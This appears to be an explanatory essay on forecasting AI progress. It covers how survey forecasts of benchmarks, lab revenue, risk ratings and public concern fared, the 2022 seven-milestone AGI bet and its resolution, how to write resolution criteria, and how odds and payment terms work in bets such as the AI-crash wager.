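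An accurate benchmark forecast can still be a poor guide to how well products work. University students solved 72.4% of the original OSWorld tasks, so a score of 72.6% suggests that by the end of 2025 AI could handle routine computer work about as well as they could. But that same year, Newport watched OpenAI's agent struggle with a drop-down menu. One reason may be that an AI can do many OSWorld tasks by typing commands instead of using menus and buttons.

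Other forecasters have done much worse on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an expert panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the panel had expected slower progress.

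Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on these questions averaged −0.014, against +0.059 for the group with later timelines. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time. Epoch AI adds that people who doubt that the tests measure what matters can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have late timelines.

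### How the revenue forecast went wrong

The organisers asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. They left out Google, Microsoft and other large companies because outsiders could not separate their AI revenue from the rest. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

The survey materials gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, made up of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI. OpenAI's figure was from August 2024 and had grown to about $5.5 billion by December. Adding about $0.9 billion for Anthropic gives a better starting value of $6.4 billion, even without xAI.

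Epoch AI says the forecasts missed mainly because many respondents expected revenue only to double or triple. The median forecast implied slightly faster growth, since $16 billion is 3.4 times $4.7 billion. The next table applies the different growth rates to the two starting values.

| Starting value | Growth over the year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 3.4-fold, as the median forecast implied | $16 billion |
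| $6.4 billion | 3-fold | $19.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3.4-fold | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.8-fold, as happened | $30.4 billion |

The correct starting value would have raised the median forecast by a factor of 1.36. The remaining gap, from $21.8 billion to $30.4 billion, is a factor of 1.40. The old baseline therefore contributed almost as much to the error as the underestimate of growth, and it was easier to avoid. Forecasters could have spotted the problem from the survey materials, which included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. That projection implied a still higher annualised figure by December.

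Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue over the whole year. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two meant revenue over the whole year, and the rest were vague. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, admits to this confusion in a post on Planned Obsolescence. Cotra predicted about $17 billion, which was close to the companies' revenue over the year. But Cotra probably reached that figure by multiplying the survey's annualised baseline, so the confusion would not have changed the forecast.

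The respondents were also too confident about revenue. They could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with between 70% and 87% for the five benchmarks.

In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), 13 forecasters answered the same question, and their combined estimate reached $29.8 billion. Their task was much easier because they could revise their estimates during 2025, so comparing their result with a forecast made a year ahead would be unfair. The result shows that the information was becoming public during the year, which gave a bettor who could still trade in the autumn a large advantage over one who had committed in January.

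Revenue figures also have weaknesses. Epoch AI builds its series from company disclosures and media reports, so the dates and amounts are uneven. Companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic records the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI records only its share, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). In 2025 xAI bought the social network X, which would have added advertising revenue to the total if the organisers had not decided to estimate the AI part separately.

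### Risk ratings and the lost question on persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, set out how the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities and rate them from low to critical. The survey organisers asked whether the ratings in four areas would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rise in the rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
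| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning. Because there would be no more persuasion ratings, the organisers could not resolve the question or score any of the forecasts.

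The organisers could keep two other questions because OpenAI released the relevant systems before it changed the framework. It had given its Deep Research agent a medium rating for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model a medium rating for autonomy. If the change had come first, the organisers would probably have lost the autonomy question too, since the new framework has no category of that name.

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question ambiguous, because OpenAI had narrowed the category to biological and chemical threats. The final results count it as a yes. That decision is defensible, since OpenAI later raised its biological rating to high and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 also met the old standard. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.14 on the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone. Adding the weapons question and counting it as a yes raises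 the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Many respondents who doubted that the weapons rating would rise argued that models would not help experts invent truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But the old standard also allowed a high rating for models that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, so the company could raise the rating without any such breakthrough.

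A company's rating of its own models is probably the weakest of these indicators for a bet about deployment, though it is more useful for a bet about what the company will admit. The company decides when to test, what counts as a pass and whether to keep the rating category, and a higher rating doesn't show that anyone is using the model.

### Public concern

Each month the polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Respondents to the forecasting survey predicted what share would name computers or advancing technology by the end of 2025. The share was about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%.

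In April 2025, 2% of people named education, 2% named crime and violence, and 1% each named terrorism and taxes. The respondents' forecast of 2% for technology therefore meant that it would soon rank with some of the most familiar issues in American politics. Epoch AI sees this as a case of technologists overestimating how much their technology matters to other people.

The measure is also crude. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people, so one or two answers can change the result noticeably. The organisers reduced this problem by averaging the last four monthly polls, as set out in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. They also planned for Gallup introducing a separate category for AI, a precaution missing from the question about persuasion. But respondents name only what they consider most important, so a war or a recession can push AI down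 the list even while people grow more worried about it. Cotra calls the measure awkward and would prefer to track AI's typical rank among issues.

### The 2026 survey

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI helps developers, and public opinion. Two other sets of forecasts on these subjects can be compared with events. In January, Cotra published personal median forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, along with some predictions about particular tasks. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have been betting on several questions copied from the survey. Neither set represents the views of the survey's respondents as a whole.

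One question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale. Such an index stays useful longer than a single test because its makers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. At the start of the year the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. In April, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* were centred on about 174. By late November the best models of both Anthropic and OpenAI had scored 174, as Parekh reports. That was five points above Cotra's median and very close to the centre of the traders' odds, though the traders had three more months of information. They had put 28% on the range from 170 up to 175 and 26% on the next range, so one more point in December would change which traders win.

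Revenue has again grown faster than forecast. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. Anthropic then reported about $81 billion as of 31 October, in a securities filing covered by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI at about $70 billion, which brings the two companies' total to roughly $151 billion. xAI, now owned by SpaceX, would add little, since its annualised revenue was below $1 billion before the sale.

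Cotra's forecast seems to contain an arithmetic error. The post describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting value of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $152 billion, almost exactly the November total.

Repeating the previous year's growth would also have worked well for 2026. The two companies' revenue grew about 4.7-fold in 2025, and the same growth from $30 billion gives $141 billion. But this method would have failed a year earlier. Revenue roughly tripled in 2024, and repeating that would have predicted about $20 billion for the end of 2025 instead of the actual $30 billion. Growth has sped up in both years, but a forecaster can't assume it will keep doing so. Anthropic warns in its own filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

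The scenario *AI 2027* also underestimated the leading company's revenue but overestimated its valuation. The AI Futures Project projected that this company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue has far exceeded $55 billion, but its valuation is about $1.2 trillion, less than half the projected figure.

Survey respondents also had to forecast how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes half the time. Under the rules in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the answer comes from a line fitted to all the record-setting models of the 12 months up to the latest record. This reduces the effect of one unusual result, but it would also make a halt in measurement look like steady progress.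 A trader calculated early in the year that if METR never published another measurement, the answer would be 3.7 months, close to the middle of the market's odds in March.

METR needs new and longer tasks to test the best models. When Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, and METR could not measure 24 hours accurately with the tasks it had. Cotra's forecast implies a doubling about every five months. New results can also arrive while people are still forecasting, as o3's did during the 2025 survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast was that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results before that survey closed.

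The choice of poll affects whether the starting value for public opinion is positive or negative. The 2026 survey uses YouGov's poll and subtracts the share of Americans who think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits from the share who think the reverse. The last result before the survey was −11 points, and in April the odds in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* were centred on about −14. Cotra forecast +4, working from a David Shor poll in which optimists led pessimists by 4.4 points. Two people who agree about how Americans feel could therefore make opposite forecasts because they have different polls in mind. If YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of 2026, the organisers will mark the question ambiguous.

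## Writing criteria that both sides can apply

The AI Digest's organisers had to drop their question about persuasion because they had not written down how to settle it if OpenAI stopped publishing the rating. People who bet against each other need such written rules, called resolution criteria, before they start, because afterwards each of them wants a particular answer.

### The parts of a criterion

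A full criterion for a forecast about AI covers seven things:

- The event, including whether one demonstration is enough or customers have to be using the system.
- The threshold, as a number with a unit, and preferably with a figure for how people do on the same task.
- The date by which the event must happen, and a later date by which the evidence must be public, since a company may not publish a December result until February.
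- The admissible evidence, meaning who may report the result and what the report must contain.
- Limits on cost and human help, such as how many attempts the system gets and whether a person may step in.
- Exclusions for cheating, above all for training a model on the test questions.
- A default in case the evidence never appears. The bettors can count the event as not having happened, cancel the bet, or agree to run the test themselves.

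Forecasters often forget the default. If they leave it out, silence usually counts as "no", which favours whoever bet against the event.

### Seven events in one bet

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a probability of more than 30% that the world was three to seven years from extremely dangerous AI. It urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, who study AI progress, thought the claim was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven events would occur by 1 January 2026.

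| Subject | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | An AI scores above 80% in every subject |
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | An AI scores above 90% without using a calculator or running code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems with its first answer, passing every test case |
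| International Mathematical Olympiad | An AI shows that it can win a gold medal, on problems that were clearly not in its training data |
| Training run | A company trains one model using more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion |
| Dishes | A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

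A forum member called Tomás B. took the bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took a second version, with a deadline of 1 January 2030 and different odds.

Barnett said so many of the events were test scores because some people expect AI to have almost no economic effect until it suddenly becomes far more capable than humans, so they would not have accepted a bet on economic effects. They did expect test scores to rise first, as Barnett did. A reader objected that the list still missed the point, because an AI could become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, thought that only the MMLU and APPS events were likely in the future the post described.

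### The fine print on robots, cars and computing

The offer included a paragraph of detail on each event. For the dishes, Barnett and Besiroglu required a public video or report that gave the robot's failure rate and let a viewer time it on at least ten dishes. The robot had to take less than 120% of the average human time, which they would take from a published time study. Fewer than 1% of full loading-and-unloading tests could include an error, defined as anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. The robot also had to handle dishes as it found them, without preprogrammed movements.

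These rules soon proved useful. A reader suggested that the robot maker Boston Dynamics had already done the job in 2016, and Barnett replied that the video showed a machine putting one cup in a dishwasher and one can in the rubbish, apparently by a fixed program. But the rules also required a great deal of evidence. Even a robot that never failed would need about 300 tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1%, because a robot that fails 1% of the time would pass 299 tests in a row about 5% of the time. No robotics company would film that many loads of dishes to settle a $500 bet between other people. If the two sides disagreed about a video, they would email its first author to ask whether the robot qualified, but the author would have a reason to say yes.

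The criteria still had gaps. One reader asked whether the robot had to do the washing or could leave that to the dishwasher. Another imagined a machine that might pass the test with almost no intelligence. It would be too big for a kitchen, sort cutlery with an electromagnet, separate plates in a wind tunnel and use foam padding to prevent breakages.

For the cars, Tesla itself had to publish the error rate. The rate had to include mistakes that a human driver had prevented, so crash statistics for cars with an attentive driver would not have been enough. It also had to cover the normal range of weather and roads. A mistake counted as major if, without human intervention, the car would have hit something, grossly broken a traffic law, endangered someone's life or failed to reach its destination.

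The training run had the most detailed rules. The person betting on fast progress would name a run, and both sides would estimate how much computing it had used. They would price that computing at the lowest current rate from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, then convert the result to 2022 dollars. If the run had finished more than two years before the bet ended, they would raise the cost to allow for falling prices, using either a credible estimate or 30% a year, whichever favoured the opponent of the person who named the run. A three-year-old run that would cost $400 million at current prices would count as $400 million ÷ 0.7³, or about $1.17 billion.

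The two-year rule created an odd jump in adjusted costs. A training run that finished 23 months before the end would get no adjustment, but one that finished 25 months before the end would have its cost roughly doubled if the adjustment covers the whole period. Readers also confused the price of a run with the price of a machine. When the British government announced £900 million for a supercomputer in March 2023, one reader told Barnett he might be about to lose. Barnett answered that only the cost of a single training run counted, and that a machine used for many runs would not qualify.

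### The chance of at most one event in seven

A bet that "no more than one" of seven events will happen can be risky even if each event is unlikely, because seven events give the other side many chances. If the events are independent and each has probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)^7 and the chance that exactly one happens is 7p(1 − p)^6. The offerers win in both cases.

| Chance of each event | None happens | Exactly one happens | Offerers win |
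|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 37% | 85% |
| 20% | 21% | 37% | 58% |
| 30% | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 3% | 13% | 16% |

At equal stakes, Barnett and Besiroglu needed at least a 50% chance of winning, so the average probability of the events could be no higher than about 23%. Someone who gave each event a 30% chance would have expected each one not to happen, but should still have bet against them.

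But the events were not really independent. If slow and fast progress are equally likely, and each event has a 10% chance under slow progress and a 50% chance under fast progress, each event's average chance is still 30%. The offerers now win about 46% of the time instead of 33%, mainly because slow progress would make all seven events less likely.

One easy item greatly lowers the offerers' chance of winning. If one event is certain and the other six have a 20% chance each, the offerers win only if none of the six happens, and their chance falls from 58% to 26%. Barnett soon faced a similar situation, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH in June 2022. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. If he had treated the MATH event as certain, he could have kept his 50% estimate only by giving each of the other events about an 11% chance.

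### Conceding before the deadline

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. None of the seven events had clearly happened when Barnett conceded. GPT-4 averaged about 86% on MMLU, and readers took that as the first event, but the bet required 80% in every subject. Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published the score for each subject, and said that if it had not, it was unclear whether GPT-4 met the condition. He was also considering paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory. When he conceded, he thought he would probably lose and that any win would be on a technicality.

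Before conceding, Barnett had reviewed his seven predictions and decided that he had reasoned poorly about almost all of them.

| Subject | What Barnett thought he had misjudged |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores were heading above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone earns 25% |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems need only routine calculation |
| APPS | Programs could pass all the test cases without being correct |
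| Olympiad | A gold medal may be easier to win than he had been led to believe |
| Training run | Computing for the largest runs was doubling every six months |
| Dishes | Nothing; he still thought this prediction fundamentally right |
| Driving | 100,000 miles is not very far, and most people drive much further in a lifetime |

If training runs double in size every six months, they go through seven doublings in three and a half years, a 128-fold increase. If prices stayed the same and a run cost $8 million at the start, one at the end would cost about $1 billion.

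Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken the bet, since anyone who knew the tests could have seen these problems. But his readers also disagreed widely. One who worked with robots wrongly expected that the four test and contest results would still not be achieved by 2030, while another wrongly expected all seven events by 2024.

### Tests with the wrong reputation

Barnett had believed MATH was hard because other people, including its makers, had written that it was. After Minerva's result he downloaded the problems and found many so simple that an ordinary calculation program could solve them. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do.

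There was little evidence on how well people do at MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes a trial in which a few university students attempted 20 problems. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time olympiad gold medallist got 18, or 90%, and made only small arithmetic errors. The bet required a score above 90%, so the medallist would have narrowly missed it. That may explain why the threshold looked so demanding. But a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. The medallist's mistakes were also a poor guide to what an AI would find difficult.

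Barnett thought the MMLU threshold too low, but for at least one subject it was probably too high for an honest test-taker to reach. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts check 100 questions from each subject. Of the virology questions, 57% contained errors and about a third had the wrong official answer. Someone who knew every correct answer would therefore score about 67% on that sample. The leading models of 2024 scored at most 60% on the virology questions as originally marked, although several scored above 90% on the questions without errors.

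A model would almost certainly have to reproduce memorised wrong answers to exceed 80% in virology, and the bet excluded such results as cheating. Because Barnett and Besiroglu required a high score in every subject, the bet depended on the worst-edited part of the test.

### Evidence that nobody has to publish

Tesla had no obligation to publish the figure that the bet required, and would have had little reason to unless the figure was flattering. Two readers asked why the event should depend on Tesla, and one suggested accepting any self-driving service, such as Waymo or Aurora. That change would have brought the criterion closer to the disagreement, which was about how good AI would become, but it would still have relied on companies to report their own mistakes.

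The training run raised a similar difficulty, because the leading companies rarely say how much computing a model took. The bettors would have had to work from outside estimates, and the price they assumed for each chip could have decided whether a run qualified. At $3 an hour for each chip, $1 billion pays for 100,000 chips for 139 days, and at $2 an hour it pays for 208 days. A 170-day run on that many chips would therefore cost more than $1 billion at the higher price but less at the lower one.

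An ability can exist without anyone demonstrating it on the named test, and APPS is an example. The best published score on its competition-level problems appears to be 38.0%, from *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026). *SEMAG* (2026) reports 32.6% for its own method and 34.8% for a rival. All three results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, although both papers appeared in March 2026.

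Much better AI programmers already existed. At the world finals of a leading university programming contest in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10 (Willison, 2025). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports gold-medal results on the same contest and on the 2025 informatics olympiad, from a general-purpose model without special training for either. Such models would probably do very well on APPS too, but developers had moved on to newer tests, and the bet did not require anyone to run APPS.

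A reader predicted this problem for the dish robot in 2022. The reader wrote that AI experts might one day be able to program the robot in a weekend but not bother, because they were busy or because a photograph of a robot holding a large knife would be bad publicity. A bettor who wants to know about ability should therefore set aside money to run the test. If the bet is about deployment, the bettor can treat the lack of interest as part of the answer, since it keeps the robot from being used.

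### Thresholds without a human comparison

Barnett meant the driving threshold to represent human performance, but chose 100,000 miles without finding out how well people drive. In his review he considered it too easy, while a reader suspected it was too hard, thinking most people would make a risky blunder over that distance. They could not settle the question with crash statistics, because the bet also counted gross traffic violations and failures to arrive. They needed to know how often a driving instructor in the passenger seat would have to grab the wheel from a human driver, and neither had that figure.

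For MMLU, readers had human scores for comparison, and these made Barnett's view of the threshold look too harsh. One reader pointed out that ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%, so 80% is difficult for a person even though guessing earns 25%. The dish robot criterion set a human standard for speed but not for breakages. A robot that dropped a plate in 2% of loads would have failed, though many households might fail the same test.

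### What had happened by 1 January 2026

Two of the seven events had happened, and a third was open to argument.

| Subject | Literally met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Apparently not | No published result seems to show more than 80% in every subject |
| MATH | Yes, with room for dispute | Leading models had passed 90% by early 2025 |
| APPS | Apparently not | Published scores were less than half the threshold |
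| Olympiad | Yes | A Google model reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Training run | Unsettled | Outsiders could only estimate the computing and its price |
| Dishes | Apparently not | No public test seems to have met the speed and reliability rules |
| Driving | No | Tesla had not published the required error rate |

The olympiad result is the clearest. According to *Riemann-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini with Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, and the contest's coordinators certified the score as gold-medal standard. The problems were new, so the model could not have seen them in training, and it worked without tools.

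Models including OpenAI's o1 had passed 90% on MATH, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found its own model about level with o1 on mathematics. A determined opponent could still have objected that developers often report scores on a sample of 500 problems, while the bet named the whole benchmark. The ban on calculators also matters, because some high scores on other mathematics tests come from models that can run code. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, got 99.5% on a 2025 high-school contest by running code.

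Cheating is harder to rule out. One of Barnett's readers cited a study suggesting that MATH problems had leaked into training data, because models did worse when researchers changed the numbers. Another replied that new numbers can make a problem harder for people too, and that the researchers had not tested people. A third pointed to a similar check on easier word problems, in which the GPT and Claude models' scores had hardly dropped. On balance MATH should count, but companies do not publish their training data, so a bettor could neither prove nor disprove a charge of cheating.

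Two events are enough for the offerers to lose, so they were right to concede early, but the margin was narrower than their concessions suggest. If a judge had rejected MATH, only the olympiad would have counted for certain, and the two sides would have been arguing over cloud prices. MMLU and APPS, the two events that the original post's author had thought likely, were among those that did not literally happen.

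### Events that nobody can observe directly

Some forecasts are about questions that no test or company report can settle, such as whether AI progress has been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 300 experts for predictions. The institute described three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, it asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match.

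This lets the institute score the forecast by counting the votes in 2030. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes related measures that compare forecasters' predictions with those of their peers rather than with events. The LEAP question instead uses the panel's future opinion as a stand-in for the event.

The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. But the institute wrote in its November 2025 report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

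Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share this expert expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but has less faith in the panel, and expects shares of 80% and 20%. The average is again 26%, so the two experts would write down the same number although the first thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the second does.

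The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses squared error, so the first expert should answer 26%. If it used absolute error, the same expert should answer 10%, the share that has a four-in-five chance of occurring. Few people would work this out partway through a long survey, and at least one experienced forecaster among the participants later said he had misread the question. So nobody can be sure which question the respondents behind the 23% figure were answering.

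Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also agreed to make clear that panellists were choosing the best match, which doesn't have to come true in full. This matters most for the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, though less quickly than most people. Someone who expects less than that still has to choose "slow", because the survey has no lower option.

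One of the report's authors argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, which rest on many other questions. That is fair, but readers looking for experts' probability of rapid progress would have turned to this number first. The institute could have avoided the problem by asking panellists separately for their own probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score, and for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, which the institute can check in 2030.

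### Rewriting a forecast about an AI assistant

The prediction "By the end of 2027, an AI assistant will be able to book your travel as well as a person can" has a date and a recognisable event, but it also has several of the faults in the 2022 bet. It specifies no test, it sets no numerical threshold for "as well as a person", and a company's promotional video might count as proof. Two people who disagree about it could bet on the following version instead.

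| Part | Usable wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI assistant on sale to the public in the United States takes written travel requests and prepares the bookings, stopping at the final payment page |
| Threshold | At least 90 of 100 requests correct in every detail, including dates, names, price limit and baggage |
| Date | The assistant must be on sale by 31 December 2027, and the test must end by 31 March 2028 using a version available on the earlier date |
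| Evidence | Screen recordings of all 100 attempts, marked by someone who does not know which side each bettor took |
| Cost and human help | A subscription of no more than $50 a month, one attempt per request, and no help from the user or the company's staff |
| Cheating | The bettors keep the requests secret until the test, and the company may not adapt the product to them |
| Missing evidence | The bettors share the cost of the test. If no product on sale accepts such requests, the prediction is wrong. If one bettor refuses to pay for the test, that bettor loses |

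Before agreeing to the threshold, the bettors should pay two human assistants to attempt the same 100 requests. A threshold of 90 matches the original prediction if the assistants average 90, but if they average 75, it would require the AI to do much better than a person. The requests should use relative dates, such as "a Friday six weeks from now", so they still work in 2028.

This version measures the capability of a product on sale, so the bet would resolve the same way even if nobody bought the product. A bet on deployment would need a different measure, such as the share of travellers who tell a named survey that an AI made their last booking.

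The number of requests also matters, because luck has more effect on a small test. An assistant with a true success rate of 85% would succeed on at least 90 of 100 requests about one time in ten. With only 20 requests, as in the human trial on MATH, it would succeed on at least 18 about four times in ten.

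## Setting the odds and the terms of payment

Two people who have agreed on the criteria for a bet still have to decide how much each will risk, when the loser will pay, and what happens if the loser can't or won't pay. These choices hardly matter in a bet that lasts a few months, but they can matter as much as the criteria when the bet runs for several years or one side expects AI to upend the economy.

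### The break-even probability

Suppose a bettor risks a stake S to win an amount W, and has a probability p of winning. The average gain is pW − (1 − p)S. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = S ÷ (S + W)

A bettor who puts the chance of winning above this figure expects to profit. The opponent, who risks W to win S, expects to profit if they put the bettor's chance of winning below it. Two people who disagree in this way can therefore both expect to profit from the same bet.

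### The bet on an AI market crash

In April 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who posts as Remmelt and campaigns to restrict AI companies, sought to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) offered to pay $3,125 if there was no crash and asked for $25,000 if there was one. He said the odds implied a 12.5% chance of a crash, but those amounts are in a ratio of 1:8, so he would have broken even at 11.1%. At 1:7 odds he would have risked $3,571 to win $25,000.

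Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, accepted the challenge on different terms. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if there is. Remmelt's break-even probability of a crash is 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or 16.7%.

| Bettor | Chance of a crash, in the bettor's view | Expected gain |
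|---|---|---|
| Remmelt | 25% | 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500 |
| Abramovitch | 4% | 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800 |

The two expected gains add up to $6,300, which is the 21-point gap between the bettors' probabilities multiplied by the $30,000 at stake. The odds only determine how they divide that sum. For each to expect $3,150, they would have had to set the break-even probability at 14.5%, with Remmelt risking $4,350 against Abramovitch's $25,650. They can't both be right to expect a gain. If the true chance of a crash was 10%, Remmelt lost $2,000 on average and Abramovitch gained the same amount.

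They count it as a crash if at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt had wanted to measure investment, because he thought investors might pull out while customers kept paying. Abramovitch objected that interest rates, tariffs or a single large funding round could distort investment figures. Remmelt accepted the revenue criteria, and noted that he had asked for long odds in return. But odds of five to one are much less attractive on a collapse in revenue than on a slump in investment. Eleven days after announcing the bet, he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in eight. At that probability his expected loss was $1,250, but he kept to the agreement.

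By early 2026 Remmelt could no longer win. The forum commenter Lee Bousfield pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, more than eight times the threshold. By a cautious estimate, it had taken in another $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its threshold for both years. Revenue already earned counts towards the year's total whatever happens later, and a collapse at Nvidia would meet only one of the criteria. Abramovitch agreed, asked Remmelt for payment and said he would happily make a similar bet again.

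### What the odds reveal about belief

Remmelt's first offer would have broken even at an 11.1% chance of a crash. He had guessed that the chance that year was 40%, though without precise criteria in mind. When a reader asked why the odds were so poor, he answered, "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it." He posted the same offer on LessWrong, where one reader thought the odds made him look optimistic about AI. Another replied that a bettor should offer the worst odds that someone will accept, whatever the bettor believes. The first reader countered that this works only if nobody else is offering better odds.

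Offering or accepting a bet therefore reveals only a bound on the bettor's probability estimate. Remmelt's offer showed that he put the probability of a crash above 11.1%, and Abramovitch's acceptance of the final terms showed that he put it below 16.7%.

The 2030 version of the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered on seven AI milestones is easy to misread for the same reason. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, so Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett thought he was more likely to lose than win, but still considered the bet worthwhile. One critic noted that only someone more than 70% confident that the milestones would be reached should take such a bet, while the post that had provoked the offer gave dangerous AI only about a 30% chance of arriving soon. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took that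 danger seriously should think them much more likely than 30%.

Even the bound assumes that a bettor values every dollar equally. Suppose two people have $50,000 each in savings and care about percentage changes in their wealth, a common way to model risk aversion. At the stakes of the crash bet, one would bet on a crash only if they put its chance above about 21%, and the other would bet against it only if they put its chance below about 12%. Someone who put it at 18% would refuse both sides. At stakes of $50 and $250, the range of probabilities at which someone would refuse both sides shrinks to almost nothing.

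But people can also bluff cheaply when the stakes are small, so Abramovitch preferred betting thousands of dollars to betting $50 against $250. A reader added that the size of the bet relative to the bettor's income is what counts.

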